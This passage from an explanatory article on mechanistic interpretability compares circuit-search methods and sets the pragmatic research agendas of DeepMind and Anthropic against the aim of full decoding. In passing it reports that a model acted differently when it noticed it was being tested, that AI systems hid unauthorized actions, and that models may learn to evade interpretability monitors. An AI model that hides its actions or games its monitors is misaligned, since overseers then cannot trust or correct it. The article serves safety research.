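2. Remove the first half and test what is left.
3. If it still works, remove half of the remaining neurons as well. If it fails, put back half of those just removed.
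4. Continue until removing one particular neuron makes the difference between working and failing.

With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The result may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

ACDC removes one connection at a time, which makes it fast enough to run but unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem. A simplified example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how this kind of search can go wrong. A network combines three components with XOR. Component 1 holds the right answer, and components 2 and 3 hold the same irrelevant input, so they cancel. Removing either 2 or 3 alone spoils the output, so the search keeps both. Removing them together would leave component 1, which gives the right answer by itself.

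They also proved that if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, then removing components one at a time leaves a circuit with no superfluous group. The XOR example violates this condition because component 1 works alone but fails once component 2 is added.

These results describe the worst case. An analyst has to decode only one network, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this, citing circuits that turned out to be unfaithful or to contain unnecessary parts. They also note that an analyst can translate the single-input search into a standard logic problem that good solvers exist for, though solvers can get stuck, as Alex's did on the Jane Street network. An analyst should therefore treat the output of an automatic search as one working circuit, not as the smallest or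 the only one.

A stronger guarantee takes much more computing time. Hadad and colleagues used small networks to compare an ordinary search, which tests circuits on sample images, with one that proves the circuit stays close to the network under every small change to those images. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the ordinary search took 0.31 seconds on average and the proving search took 612 seconds. The extra time mattered because only 19.2% of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed close to the network under all such changes. On a network for small photographs, the times were 0.23 and 2,971 seconds, and 46.5% of the circuits from the ordinary search did.

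These results concern only localisation, not the work of explaining what the parts do.

### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on concrete tasks. The eight people who signed the post include researchers who had spent years on full decoding, with work on modular addition, group operations, copy suppression, ACDC and Chinchilla.

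The best argument for trying simple methods first is that they often work better than complex ones. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it noticed that someone was testing it. According to the summary of Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), activation steering worked better than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends starting with methods such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and turning to complex ones only when these fail.

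In an interview with Robert Wiblin on the race to read AI minds, Nanda also said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people hope for. As Wiblin summarises the alternative, partial understanding that picked up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

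Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year, but Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. The team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" in such cases, and they can't wait for a complete decoding.

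This development also weakens part of DeepMind's argument. Its team recommends first trying methods that take little effort, such as reading a model's written reasoning, but that becomes less useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the original aim in the personal opinion piece *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model might be well-behaved or only pretending to be.

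Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working on future models.

Gao also thinks that progress is real and measurable. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Circuits in weight-sparse transformers explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the networks are different. Gao also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests, so there is plenty of room for measurable progress, but the goal is still far away.

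One commenter on Gao's post argues that the goal is unattainable, however much work people put in, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in their head. Gao could answer that a person only needs to be able to work out the answer to any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of that answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it, which again involves all the detail. Gao could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty, but then the aim is hard to distinguish from DeepMind's. The commenter became less optimistic about this weaker aim after seeing how hard self-repair and negative heads make it in practice.

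### Where they disagree

Both sides think decoding takes a great deal of work today, and Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible". They disagree more about how likely that work is to produce useful results in time. Another commenter on Gao's post supports research that could produce results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, while Anthropic's team is planning for the next 18 months. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years could share Gao's estimate of how long decoding will take and still choose Lindsey's priorities.

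Results from 2026 have made full decoding somewhat more likely to succeed. Cammarata, after months on ten curve neurons and many more months on newer networks, now thinks the outlook is far better than feared. Language models also do some of the work. But the interactions between components remain even when the neurons are readable and the work is partly automated, and Anthropic's team changed its priorities even though its researchers had found encouraging results about neurons.

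The two sides also disagree about the value of partial understanding, which depends on the problem. Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of a model's concepts. If the missing 10% are random, the monitor will still catch most problems, and other methods can catch some of the rest. But if training has rewarded the model for avoiding detection, the dangerous concepts may be concentrated in that 10%. A commenter on Gao's post similarly argues that using an interpretability signal to improve a model encourages it to hide what the signal detects. Full understanding might be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this.

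Critics also object to how DeepMind's approach selects research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's insides, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it leads to understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. These are good reasons for some researchers to keep working on full decoding, but they don't make it the right method for someone with a specific question about a model.

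### Choosing a method

Many questions about a network have a cheaper answer:

| Question | Cheaper method | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the network give the right answers? | Test it, on every input if possible | Most networks have too many inputs |
| Is a known concept present? | Train a classifier on the activations | Finds only what someone looks for |
| How can someone change a behaviour? | Steer the model or retrain it | Doesn't reveal the cause, and may affect other behaviours |
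| Which parts matter for a task? | Run an automatic circuit search | Doesn't show what the parts do |

Testing the permutation networks on every input takes about two seconds and shows exactly how accurate they are, so measuring their accuracy doesn't require knowing how they work. The repairs that stopped a small model from looping didn't require a complete explanation of the model either.

Full decoding is worth trying when the question is about the mechanism and the network is small enough. Researchers who want to know whether training produces the Clock or the Pizza algorithm have to decode the network, because both algorithms give the right answers. Full decoding is also worth trying on a small network that does one fixed job and has too many possible inputs to test. An explanation of such a network can support a proof about all inputs, as it did for the transformers that find the largest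 of four numbers.

Small networks are also worth decoding to test the methods, especially when someone already knows the right answer. A part of a large model can justify weeks of work if many behaviours depend on it. The account of head 10.7 applies to ordinary text in general, so later analysts can reuse it on new tasks.

There is no good way to answer some important questions about large language models. For example, a company may want to know that its model will never help with a certain kind of attack, whatever a user types. Testing can't cover every prompt, a classifier can miss an unfamiliar form of the request, and nobody can decode the whole model. The company can still decode the parts involved in known failures to help it design better tests, but this won't guarantee that the model never helps with such an attack.
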